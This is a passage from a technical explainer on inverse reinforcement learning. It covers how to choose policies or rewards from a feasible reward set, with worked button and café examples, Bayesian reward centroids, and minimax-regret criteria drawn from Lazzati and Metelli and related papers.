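The choice of loss matters even for similar tasks. Suppose a demonstrator has a regret of 0.3 and a learner is evaluated in the same environment. If the learner copies the demonstrator exactly, it has an imitation loss of zero but a planning loss of 0.3. If it finds the optimal policy instead, it has a planning loss of zero but an imitation loss of 0.3, because imitation loss counts any difference in return, including an improvement.

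The learner doesn't know the target, so it cannot calculate its true loss. But if the model of behaviour is right, the target is somewhere in the feasible set, and the true loss is no more than the largest loss over the set. Lazzati and Metelli therefore look for a single x such that

L(r, x) ≤ τ for every feasible reward r,

where τ is the largest loss the user will tolerate. The smallest τ for which such an x exists is the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application.

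### The three actions again

In the earlier three-action example, the feasible rewards for a₁, a₂ and a₃ are (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), with Δ between 0 and 1. A learner that always takes a₁ loses at most Δ, so it satisfies the new condition if the tolerance is at least Δ.

A learner that mixes the first two actions can do better. If it takes a₁ with probability q and a₂ otherwise, it loses 1 − q under the first reward and qΔ under the second. Raising q reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at q = 1/(1 + Δ), where both losses are Δ/(1 + Δ).

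| Δ | Largest loss, always a₁ | Best probability of a₁ | Largest loss, best mixture | Largest loss, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest taking a₁ and a₂ with equal probability. This loses 0.5 under the first reward however small Δ is, so it is the best choice only when Δ is 1. They also give the uninformativeness as Δ, which is correct only if the learner cannot mix actions.

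### Zero tolerance

Zero tolerance requires one x that is best under every feasible reward, but which other options are equally good may vary between rewards. It is therefore milder than the strict condition, under which all feasible rewards must give the same answer, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the strict condition as the special case of zero tolerance.

Suppose a learner knows an optimal demonstrator's policy and wants to plan in the same environment. The feasible set contains the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, and may also contain rewards under which only the demonstrator's policy is optimal. If it does, the rewards in the set have different optimal policies, and the strict condition fails. Copying the demonstrator still has zero regret under every reward in the set, so the loss-based condition does not need Skalse and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator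 takes every optimal action some of the time.

The learner has to choose carefully among the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments with a horizon of H and rewards between 0 and 1, planning with an arbitrary feasible reward can lose H, the maximum possible return. The planner might pick a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, and so end up with any policy.

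Checking the rewards two at a time is not enough to establish zero loss. Suppose three feasible rewards for a₁, a₂ and a₃ are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Any two share a best action, but no action is best under all three. The learner minimises its worst-case loss by taking each action a third of the time, which loses 1/3 under every reward.

### Which uses become possible

The two-button example shows how the same observation can be useful for one application and useless for another. Suppose the agent always presses left and the learner assumes that this is optimal. Suppose also, as Lazzati and Metelli do, that the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. Without a limit like this, the possible loss in many applications would be infinite.

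The table shows the smallest worst-case loss the learner can guarantee, before and after it watches the agent.

| Application | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the original wiring | 1 | 0 |
| Planning when each button leads to the wrong room one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Planning with the wiring swapped | 1 | 1 |
| Estimating how much better it is to press left than right, with the original wiring | 2 | 1 |
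| Recovering the four rewards (Euclidean distance) | 1 | 1 |

The relaxed condition makes the biggest difference when the wiring is slightly faulty. The strict condition rules out this application because pressing right is better under some feasible rewards. The worst of them gives 1 for pressing right, 1 for being in the prize room and 0 for everything else. With the original wiring, pressing either button returns 1 under this reward, so pressing left is optimal. With the faults, pressing left returns 0.9 and pressing right returns 1.1. A learner that always presses left therefore loses at most 0.2, and one that presses left nine times in ten loses at most 0.18. If the faults occur once in a hundred presses, always pressing left loses at most 0.02. A user might well accept such a loss when returns can be as high as 2.

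The agent's behaviour still does not help the learner plan after the swap. The learner's best option is to press each button half the time, which could lose 1, and it could have guaranteed losing no more than that without watching the agent. The behaviour also does not help the learner recover the reward itself. Rewards of 0 for everything and 1 for everything are both still feasible, so the best guess is still 0.5 for everything.

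Estimating the strength of the agent's preference falls in between. The learner finds out that pressing left is at least as good as pressing right, but the difference could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best estimate is 1, which could be wrong by up to 1. If the agent were soft-optimal and pressed left 73% of the time, a learner that knew λ was 1 would know the difference was exactly 1. Its worst-case loss after the swap would also fall, from 1 to 0.5.

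### Outputs other than a reward

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Lazzati and Metelli's main framework assigns losses only to rewards. It measures the error from using a reward r̂ when the target is r. For planning, this error is the regret, under r, of a policy that is optimal for r̂. If r̂ has several optimal policies, the error is the regret of the worst one, since a planner might return any of them.

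Errors measured this way are not symmetric. Planning with r₁, the reward for pressing left, loses nothing if the target reward is constant, but planning with a constant reward can lose 1 if the target is r₁.

An appendix to the first version extends the framework to learners that output a policy or a number directly, and the later version adopts this approach throughout. Skipping the reward can reduce the loss. In the three-action example, the best policy is a mixture of a₁ and a₂, but no reward makes that mixture the only optimal policy. Any reward that makes the mixture optimal must value both actions equally, so an ordinary planner might always take a₂ and lose 1 under the first feasible reward. A learner that must output a reward should therefore choose one that makes a₁ the best action. Its worst-case loss is then Δ, compared with Δ/(1 + Δ) for a learner that outputs a policy, which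 makes it twice as large when Δ is 1.

To compare two policies, the learner only has to output a number. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return over the feasible set and reports the midpoint. In the appendix to the first version, Lazzati and Metelli point out that not choosing a reward saves almost no computation here, because the search for the two extremes also finds the rewards that produce them. Averaging those two rewards gives a reward under which the difference in return equals the midpoint.

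Some imitation methods also find a policy without first choosing a reward. If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap between the demonstrator's return and the learner's is the sum of the absolute differences between their visitation distributions. If the learner takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, their returns are equal whatever the reward is.

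### Several applications, or one not yet known

A learner with two applications may need a different reward for each. Suppose it faces a choice between three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the feasible rewards for them are (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). If the learner has to give a planner a reward, it should choose one that makes a₃ the best action, because taking a₃ loses 0.6 under either feasible reward, while taking a₁ or a₂ could lose 1.

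Suppose the learner must also estimate how much better a₁ is than a₃. The true answer is either 0.6 or −0.4, so the best estimate is 0.1, which is wrong by 0.5 either way. But a reward that gives this estimate makes a₁ better than a₃, so a planner using it would not choose a₃. No single reward, therefore, does as well as possible in both applications. The learner can avoid the conflict by storing two rewards, or by giving the planner a policy and the other application the estimate.

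Storing separate answers becomes impractical when there are many possible questions. Lazzati and Metelli's test environment has 12 states, three actions and five steps, which allows for up to 60 million different sequences of states and actions. A reward function for that environment needs only 180 numbers, one for each state, action and step. Lazzati and Metelli therefore recommend learning a reward if the user will need to evaluate some trajectory but does not yet know which. The loss for a reward x is then its largest error over all trajectories ω:

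L(r, x) = max |G(ω; r) − G(ω; x)|,

where G(ω; r) is the return of ω under r.

If the loss from using x to evaluate trajectories is at most δ, x also gives the expected return of any policy to within δ. Planning with x then has a regret of at most 2δ, because x can overestimate the return of the chosen policy by at most δ and underestimate that of the best policy by at most δ. Both bounds hold under any dynamics, because the dynamics affect how likely a trajectory is but not its return.

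A loss that covers so many uses is rarely small. In the button example, the smallest loss the learner can guarantee is 1 both before and after it watches the agent. This is partly because a reward of 0 for everything and a reward of 1 for everything are far apart on this measure, even though the difference between them doesn't affect planning.

### Distances between rewards

STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignore differences of this kind. The first step is to convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by how they split a reward across next states. One such form lists the advantage of each action, which is how much the expected return rises if the agent takes that action once and otherwise follows a fixed policy. The second step is to rescale the standard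 forms to the same size and measure the distance between them.

In the button example, suppose the fixed policy presses each button half the time. With the original wiring, r₁ and r₂ both give pressing left an advantage of 0.5 and pressing right an advantage of −0.5, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. After the swap, the advantages change sign under r₂ but not under r₁, so the distance is as large as possible.

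Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proved that these distances limit regret in both directions. Suppose a learner replaces its policy with one that is at least as good under r̂. Its return under r can then fall by at most

U × (STARC distance between r and r̂) × (highest return under r − lowest return under r),

where U depends on the environment and the choice of distance but not on the two rewards. There is also a smaller positive constant for which some replacement of this kind loses at least the corresponding amount. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

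These guarantees apply only to the dynamics used to compute the distance. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the distance does not depend on the application. It is a cautious measure for a user who cares about only a few policies, because it accounts for the worst change of policy in the whole environment.

Because STARC distances ignore scale, they can also make an error look more serious than an absolute loss does. Under the worst feasible reward for the faulty wiring, always pressing left loses 0.2, which is small compared with the maximum return of 2 but is the full range between the returns of the best and worst policies under that reward. A learner that always presses left could therefore lose 100% of the range, however rare the faults are. The case for accepting slightly faulty wiring thus depends on a meaningful scale for rewards, such as money or time. A user without one should measure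 losses as a share of the range, and may find that the relaxed condition permits little more than the strict one did.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All the worst-case losses calculated from the feasible set assume that the set contains the target. Suppose the agent presses left by mistake, and the target makes pressing right better by 0.5 with the original wiring. A learner that assumes the agent is optimal calculates that copying the agent loses nothing, but the true loss is 0.5. A learner that assumes only that the agent's regret is at most 0.5 correctly calculates that copying the agent could lose 0.5.

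This creates a trade-off, which Lazzati and Metelli illustrate with someone demonstrating safe driving. A learner could assume that the driver is optimal, soft-optimal or nearly optimal. Assuming optimality gives a smaller feasible set than assuming near-optimality, so the calculated loss is the same or lower in every application. But the assumption is more likely to be false, and the learner cannot measure the loss that a false assumption causes. Lazzati and Metelli prefer collecting more data to strengthening the assumption. If no realistic assumption makes the calculated loss small enough, they conclude that the data are inadequate for the application.

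Research on misspecification has also moved from asking whether an error is tolerated to asking how much error is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave exact conditions for which errors each standard model of behaviour tolerates. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the learned reward exceeds a chosen threshold. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

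This can happen when preferences are weak. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 presses left 49% of the time because, under its reward, pressing right is better by 0.04. If a slight habit, unrelated to the reward, raises that frequency to 51%, the learner infers that pressing left is better by 0.04. Under a STARC distance, this is the largest possible error, because the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. Yet acting on it with the original wiring loses only 0.04, so a user whose reward has a meaningful scale might not mind.

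An error in the discount factor can do more harm. The soft-optimal agent in the two rooms has a discount factor of 0.5 and chooses the warm room 62% of the time. Suppose the learner believes that the discount factor is 0.51. One reward that fits the behaviour under this belief gives a soft value of 100 in the warm room and 0 in the cold room. Planning with that reward and the correct discount factor produces a soft-optimal policy that chooses the warm room only 38% of the time. As when the dynamics change, this happens because a shaping term for one discount factor is not a shaping term for another. The reward is as high as 99 in places, so limiting the size of rewards would also limit the harm.

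Errors in the assumed model of behaviour are unavoidable with human data. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so a day's delay matters more to them if it starts now than if it starts next month. People are also often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume that they are not. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, where wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. The model can also be learned from data, though Shah and colleagues found serious practical difficulties with this.

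A user who doubts that the demonstrator was optimal can at least repeat the calculation with looser assumptions. With the slightly faulty wiring, always pressing left loses at most 0.2 if the demonstrator was optimal under the original wiring. The limit rises to 0.28 if the demonstrator's regret could have been up to 0.1, and to 0.6 if it could have been up to 0.5.

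## Averaging over the rewards in the set

A learner can give every reward in the feasible set a weight and choose the policy that does best on average. Ramachandran and Amir took this approach in 2007. They argued that demonstrations usually contain too little information to identify one reward function, so a learner should work with a probability distribution over reward functions.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

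The method starts with a prior P(r), which states how probable each reward r is before the learner sees any behaviour. The likelihood P(D | r) is the probability of the demonstrations D if r is the target. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model, so the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that this model gives to the observed actions. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data:

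P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) · P(r).

Suppose a learner watches the agent with the two buttons under the original wiring and considers three rewards equally likely: r₁ (1 for pressing left), r₂ (1 for being in the prize room) and r₃ (1 for pressing right). At a temperature of 1, an agent with r₁ or r₂ presses left 73% of the time, and an agent with r₃ does so 27% of the time. After one left press, the posterior is 42% for r₁, 42% for r₂ and 16% for r₃. After five left presses in a row, the probability of r₃ falls to 0.3%, but r₁ and r₂ are still equally likely.

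Because r₁ and r₂ predict the same behaviour, their relative weight comes entirely from the prior, however long the learner watches. In many other statistical problems, enough data make the prior irrelevant.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for rewards that depend only on the state. A learner with no information beyond the demonstrations can treat every value between −Rmax and Rmax as equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked distribution around zero is better. For a task with a few goals, they suggest a distribution concentrated at the two extremes. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead derives the distribution over rewards from a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is.

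When a learner needs a single reward, Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean of the posterior to the most probable reward, because the posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest may represent the rest of the distribution poorly. They prove that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm chooses the most probable reward under one particular prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and the policy is fully known.

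### Why the mean reward gives the best policy

The mean has a stronger justification than being typical. Let J*(r) be the highest return that any policy can reach under r. The expected regret of a policy π is then

E[J*(r) − J(π; r)] = E[J*(r)] − E[J(π; r)] = E[J*(r)] − J(π; E[r]),

where E averages over the learner's distribution of rewards. The last step holds because return is linear in the reward. The term E[J*(r)] does not depend on π, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one with the highest return under the mean reward E[r].

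A learner can therefore average the rewards once and plan with the result, instead of comparing policies under thousands of possible rewards. The proof also works for new dynamics, because return is linear in the reward in every environment. Lazzati and Metelli extend it to planning with a limit on costs, where J*(r) becomes the highest return within the limit. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that if the lowest expected regret is zero in every environment under consideration, the mean reward is as good as the target for planning in all of them.

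Equal weights on r₁ and r₂ give a mean reward of 0.5 for pressing left and 0.5 for being in the prize room. After somebody swaps the wiring, either button returns 0.5, so the learner has no reason to prefer one. With a weight of 60% on r₁, pressing left returns 0.6 and pressing right returns 0.4.

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that planning with the mean reward may produce a policy inconsistent with the demonstrations. This can happen because a noisy model of behaviour gives some weight to every reward, including those that fit badly. The problem does not arise in the original environment if the learner averages only over rewards that make the demonstrator optimal. No policy has a higher return than the demonstrator's under any of these rewards, so none has a higher return under their average. If the demonstrator makes mistakes,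 departing from the demonstrations may be an improvement.

Calculating the mean is harder than planning with it, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm takes a random walk through a grid of reward functions, spending more time at the more probable ones, and averages the rewards it visits. Each step requires the optimal policy for a new reward, but neighbouring rewards tend to have similar optimal policies, so the algorithm can usually update the old policy with little computation. In randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the sampled mean was closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and it led to better policies. These tests measured planning in the original environments, where the choice between feasible rewards matters least.

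### The bias of a uniform prior

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a prior that is uniform over rewards need not be uniform over behaviour. A uniform distribution over a hypercube, in which every reward lies between −1 and 1, may therefore not be as neutral as it looks. It is a common choice, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, uses a uniform prior.

Their counterexample works like a choice between two cafés. An agent in a small café can stay there forever, eating its only dish, or move permanently to a larger café with two dishes. The discount factor is close to 1, so only the long-run reward matters. A policy specifies whether the agent moves and which dish it would order in the larger café, so there are four policies. Staying is optimal only if the small café's dish is the best of the three, which has a probability of 1/3 if all the rewards are uniform.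 Each policy that stays therefore has a probability of 1/6, and each that moves has a probability of 1/3.

The same problem affects noisy demonstrators. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 has two actions in a single state. If it chooses each half the time, the reward for one action can lie anywhere in a range of width 2 while both rewards stay in the hypercube. If it chooses one action a third of the time, the range shrinks to 1.31, so the uniform prior gives more weight to the indifferent agent.

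If rewards depend only on the state, then in the environment with a cold room and a warm one, always changing rooms is optimal only when both rooms have exactly the same reward. A uniform prior therefore gives this policy a probability of zero.

Whether these differences are faults depends on what the learner knows. An agent that cares only about which room it is in has no reason to keep changing rooms, and a larger café offers more chances of a good meal. Lazzati and Metelli show that, for optimal agents, the imbalance disappears on average if the transition probabilities are uniformly random, so it comes from the layout of the particular environment. They still want a prior that gives every policy the same weight, because they assume the learner knows nothing about what the demonstrator will do.

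### Bounding values and advantages

Their remedy is to limit the quantities that rewards produce. For an optimal demonstrator who takes a single action in each state, every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s, a),

where V(s) is the optimal value of the state and g(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once. Lazzati and Metelli limit V(s) to a range around zero and g(s, a) to a range from 0 to C₂, and give every reward within these limits the same weight.

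For each policy, the permitted values and losses form a box. The formula maps this box to a region of rewards and multiplies its volume by |det(I − γP_π)|, where P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy π. This factor varies between policies. In the café example with a discount factor of 0.5, it is 0.25 for an agent that stays and 0.5 for one that moves. If the boxes were the same size, the rewards that explain moving would take up twice the volume of those that explain staying.

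Lazzati and Metelli compensate by changing the size of the box. With n states, they let each value range between −B and B, where

B = C₁ / |det(I − γP_π)|^(1/n).

The values then fill a volume of (2B)ⁿ = (2C₁)ⁿ / |det(I − γP_π)|. With k actions, the losses fill a volume of C₂ raised to the power n(k − 1). Multiplying the volume of the box by the stretching factor cancels the determinant, leaving

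(2C₁)ⁿ · C₂^(n(k−1)),

which is the same for every policy. If C₁ and C₂ are large enough, the resulting set contains the whole hypercube.

Noisy demonstrators don't need this correction. Their feasible rewards are V(s) − γE[V(s′)] plus a term determined by the policy. Changing the policy shifts this set without stretching it, so if the range of V is fixed, the set has the same volume for every policy. The bound C₂ only has to be large enough to allow for the demonstrator's rarest actions.

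The new prior gives policies equal weight only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Lazzati and Metelli construct a second environment with two policies, where one policy is optimal under less than half of the weight, whatever the value of C₂. They use the prior as a mathematical device for choosing a policy and do not claim that anybody's reward follows it.

### The three centroids

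The reward centroid is the average of the rewards that remain after the learner sees the demonstrator's policy. Computing it would normally require sampling, but under the new prior it has a simple formula.

Each V(s) ranges evenly over an interval centred on zero, so it averages zero. The expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)], is a weighted sum of these values, so it also averages zero. The potential-shaping terms in the reward therefore average to zero.

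For an optimal demonstrator, only the term −g(s, a) remains. It is zero for the demonstrator's action. For any other action it is uniformly distributed between −C₂ and 0, so it averages −C₂/2. Multiplying by 2/C₂ and adding 1 turns these values into 1 and 0 without changing which policy is best. In a state the demonstrator never visits, each of the k actions is equally likely to be optimal, so the same calculation gives each action 1/k.

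For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the feasible rewards are λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], so the centroid is λ log π(a | s). For a Boltzmann demonstrator, averaging leaves β log(π(a | s) / maxₐ′ π(a′ | s)). The table leaves out the factors λ and β, which do not affect the best policy.

| Model of behaviour | Reward centroid |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the demonstrator's action, 0 for other actions in visited states, 1/k in unvisited states |
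| Soft-optimal | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann | log of π(a \| s) over the highest probability of any action in s |

The formulas for noisy demonstrators assume that the demonstrator can reach every state. For soft-optimal behaviour, the formula gives the log-policy reward, which other methods adopt as a convenient normalisation. Lazzati and Metelli instead justify it as the reward that minimises average regret under their prior.

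If the model of behaviour is right, planning with any of the three centroids in the original environment produces a policy that is optimal for the target reward. A learner can therefore do better than a demonstrator whose actions are partly random. None of the formulas contains the transition probabilities, so a learner can compute the centroid without knowing them.

The formulas cover a single demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on regret, and keep the rewards that satisfy all the limits. They require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. The remaining set still contains the constant reward, so they choose from it using an idea related to the centroids. Averaging rewards from this set cannot break the limits, because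 a demonstrator's regret under an average reward is never more than the average of its regrets under the individual rewards.

### How many demonstrations the centroids need

If the demonstrator is optimal and always takes the same action in each state, the learner only has to see every reachable state once. Let p be the probability that a single demonstration visits the state it is least likely to visit. If each demonstration has at least as many steps as there are states, the learner recovers the centroid exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

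N ≥ log(m / δ) / p

demonstrations, where m is the number of states that the demonstrator can reach. For example, with 50 such states, p = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, 70 demonstrations are enough. Longer demonstrations make p larger, so the learner needs fewer of them, but each contains more steps to record.

A noisy demonstrator requires more data because the learner has to estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action. The number of demonstrations needed to find every reward to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². Rare actions are especially difficult, since a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Lazzati and Metelli state that the number also grows in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min is a lower bound on the probability of the rarest action. But the steps of their proof give 1/π_min², which is a hundred times as large if π_min is 1%. A standard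 bound on relative errors would restore the rate they state, with a different constant.

If every reward is accurate to within ε, the return of any policy in a new environment is accurate to within ε/(1 − γ), where γ is that environment's discount factor. The regret under the true centroid is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This guarantee covers only the distance from the centroid, not the distance from the target.

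### Replaying the demonstrator's actions

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent can choose one of four directions or stay where it is. In the new environment, choosing a direction moves the agent the opposite way, and some versions also close off certain squares. The learner knew the demonstrator's exact policy in the squares the demonstrator visited.

In one test, an optimal demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In another, a noisy demonstrator varied its actions. Lazzati and Metelli compared the resulting policies with a mimic, the policy that comes closest to matching how often the demonstrator took each action in each square. The resulting policies were similar to the mimic, and both tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same squares, although those actions now led somewhere else.

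The mimic prioritised the squares that the demonstrator had visited most, while the centroid policy treated all visited squares alike. When an obstacle separated the agent from some of the visited squares, the mimic went around it. The centroid policy for a soft-optimal demonstrator settled for closer squares with a discount factor of 0.9, but also went around the obstacle with a discount factor of 0.99.

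Two simpler methods did worse by this standard. Copying the old policy gave the agent no guidance in squares the demonstrator had not visited, and the copied policy could violate the new constraints. Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour largely unrelated to the demonstrator's. The simulations did not measure regret under a target reward, so they show that the centroids preserve a pattern of actions but not whether the demonstrator would want it preserved.

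In the two-room example, the centroid could be the wrong reward to keep when the controls change. Suppose an optimal agent goes to the warm room and stays there, so the centroid gives 1 for pressing "change" in the cold room and 1 for pressing "stay" in the warm one. Somebody then swaps the controls, so that "change" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. Starting in the cold room, a learner that maximises this centroid presses "change" forever and receives the maximum reward at every step, but never reaches the warm room. If the target reward is 1 for each step in the warm room and the discount factor is 0.5, the best policy has a return of 1 and the learner's has a return of 0.

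If an optimal or Boltzmann demonstrator visits every state and there are no new constraints, the best policy under the centroid always takes the demonstrator's usual action, however the dynamics change. Planning therefore has no advantage over copying the demonstrator. It helps only if the agent must respect new constraints or find its way back from unfamiliar states.

If the learner plans in a new environment without an entropy bonus, the soft-optimal centroid can also make it prefer states where the demonstrator was predictable, even if the demonstrator had no wish to be there. This happens because an action that the demonstrator takes 95% of the time earns a reward of −0.05, while each of five equally common actions earns −1.61.

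### The swapped buttons

Equal weights on r₁ and r₂ led to a tie after the swap, but the feasible set contains many other rewards. The table shows the average over the whole set for three priors, assuming the agent is optimal and always presses left under the original wiring. In the last row, values are spread evenly around zero and losses range from 0 to 1.

| Prior | Press left | Press right | Prize room | Empty room | Choice after the swap |
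|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all four rewards, from −1 to 1 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.23 | −0.23 | Tie |
| Uniform over the two room rewards, nothing for presses | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | Right |
| Bounded values and losses | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Left |

With the uniform prior over all four rewards, seeing the agent press left is evidence that it likes the button, the prize room or both. By symmetry, the button and the prize room have the same average reward, so the learner is undecided after the swap. If only rooms can have rewards, pressing left must be evidence about the rooms.

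The centroid treats the observed behaviour as evidence about the button alone. A room is the last step of a run, so its reward equals its value. The prior centres all values on zero, whichever button the agent presses. If the prize room has a high value in one of the rewards, the formula subtracts the same amount from the reward for pressing left. On average, only the loss from pressing right remains. The learner therefore presses left, and loses 1 if the target is r₂. The centroids for noisy demonstrators also favour pressing left.

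In the states an optimal demonstrator visits, this choice comes from centring the values on zero, which amounts to assuming that a person's choices give no evidence about which states are worth reaching. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting the policies unequally changes the centroid only in states the demonstrator never visits. The assumption may be reasonable for somebody who follows a ritual, but it is a poor one for a driver on the way to a hospital. A learner with information about which case applies should include it in the prior.

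### The case for an average

Lazzati and Metelli compare averaging with two alternatives. One is the optimistic practice of planning with any feasible reward, which succeeds only by luck when the rewards disagree. The other is to minimise the largest possible regret. They consider this too cautious, since one improbable reward can determine the choice, and generally hard to compute. They add that its result depends on which bounded set of rewards the learner considers, which introduces an unknown bias.

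The argument from computation is strong, because the centroid reduces the problem to counting actions and then planning once. The argument from bias also applies to averaging because, as the three priors show, an average depends on which rewards the learner includes and how it weights them.

An average also doesn't show how much the learner could lose. In the earlier example, the feasible rewards for three actions are (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). Equal weights give an average of (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so a planner takes one of the first two actions and has an even chance of losing 1. The third action loses 0.6 under either reward, which is slightly more than the expected loss of 0.5 from the other two but less than their maximum loss.

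## Guarding against the worst reward in the set

The policy with the best average over the feasible set can still do very badly under some of the rewards in it. A learner that wants to avoid this can instead make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. In the loss framework described earlier, this means choosing the x that achieves

min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x).

The minimax choice has a worst-case loss equal to the uninformativeness of the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli recommend it because the learner knows only that the target reward is in the feasible set and has no probabilities for the rewards there.

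Suppose r₁ (1 for pressing left) and r₂ (1 for being in the prize room) are the only candidates in the swapped-buttons example. A learner that presses left with probability q has a regret of 1 − q if the target is r₁ and q if it is r₂. Setting q to 0.5 minimises the larger of the two regrets, and the learner then loses 0.5 on average under either reward.

### Return or regret

When the application is planning, the loss is regret, so the minimax choice is the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Another cautious rule is to maximise the worst-case return. The two rules agree for r₁ and r₂ but can differ elsewhere, as in this choice between two actions:

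| Action | First reward | Second reward | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A learner that maximises its lowest return always takes a₁, which loses 0.9 if the second reward is the target. A learner that minimises its largest regret takes a₂ nine times in ten, which loses only 0.09 under either reward. Song and Marrero (2026) similarly point out in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* that, in medical decisions, a policy with the best worst-case or average return may still fall far short of what was achievable under some plausible model.

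In reward learning, worst-case return has the further problem of depending on constants that behaviour does not reveal. Suppose r₂ gave 10 less for being in either room. The agent's behaviour and the regret of every policy would stay the same, but every return under r₂ would be far below every return under r₁. A learner maximising its lowest return would therefore ignore r₁ and always press right. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator is optimal, the feasible set also contains a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then has a worst-case return of zero, so the rule cannot choose between policies.

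Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, dealt with constants by measuring the learner's return relative to the demonstrator's. They assumed that the reward is a weighted average of known features, all of them desirable, with unknown weights. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator guarantees a difference of zero, so the learner's best choice is at least as good as the demonstrator's policy whatever the weights are. If some policy achieves more of every feature than the demonstrator's, the learner does strictly better. In a driving simulator, their algorithm learned to drive better than the bad driver who supplied the demonstrations.

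*Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret when users cannot state their rewards exactly. The system starts with a range for each reward and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It then asks the user whether a particular reward is above a given number, choosing questions that should reduce the regret. In the experiments, the system found near-optimal policies while many rewards were still known only imprecisely.

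Huang, Wu and colleagues went back to worst-case return in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018). Their agent chooses a policy, and the adversary chooses the reward consistent with the expert's demonstrations that gives this policy the lowest return. They assume that rewards are linear in known features. The consistent rewards then form a convex set, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and the adversary only has to consider the set's corners.

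*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example like the swapped buttons. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and either the first always earns 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The policy with the best worst-case return chooses each action half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a return of 5.

The agent in this example cannot see what it earns. If it could, one step would reveal which reward applied, and the guarantee would rise to 9.5. But if every mixture of the two rewards is also possible, the guarantee falls back to 5, because both actions might earn 0.5 at every step. Seeing the rewards still cuts the largest regret from 5 to 0.5, even with the mixtures included, because the agent can only choose the worse action on the first step. A worst-case return can therefore fail to reflect the benefit of learning, because it depends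 on a reward under which there is nothing useful to learn.

### When the learner must output a reward

A user may need a single reward function, for example to give to an existing planner. If we treat the error from using one reward when another is the target as a distance, the minimax choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the reward whose greatest distance to any member of the set is as small as possible. That greatest distance is the Chebyshev radius.

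The centre can lie outside the feasible set, so the safest reward may be one that the learner knows is not the target. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, the fast driver is late and doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. For a day when the driver is not late, one feasible reward predicts 100 and the other predicts 50. If the loss is the error in km/h, the best prediction is 75, because it is wrong by 25 in either case, while the prediction from either feasible reward could be wrong by 50.

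Whether 75 is sensible depends on the loss. If a prediction counts only as right or wrong, 75 is certain to be wrong, while 50 and 100 each have a chance of being right. The minimax rule still allows 75, because any single prediction could be wrong and so all have the same worst-case loss. Choosing 50 or 100 with equal probability is better, because the chance of being wrong is then one half under either reward.

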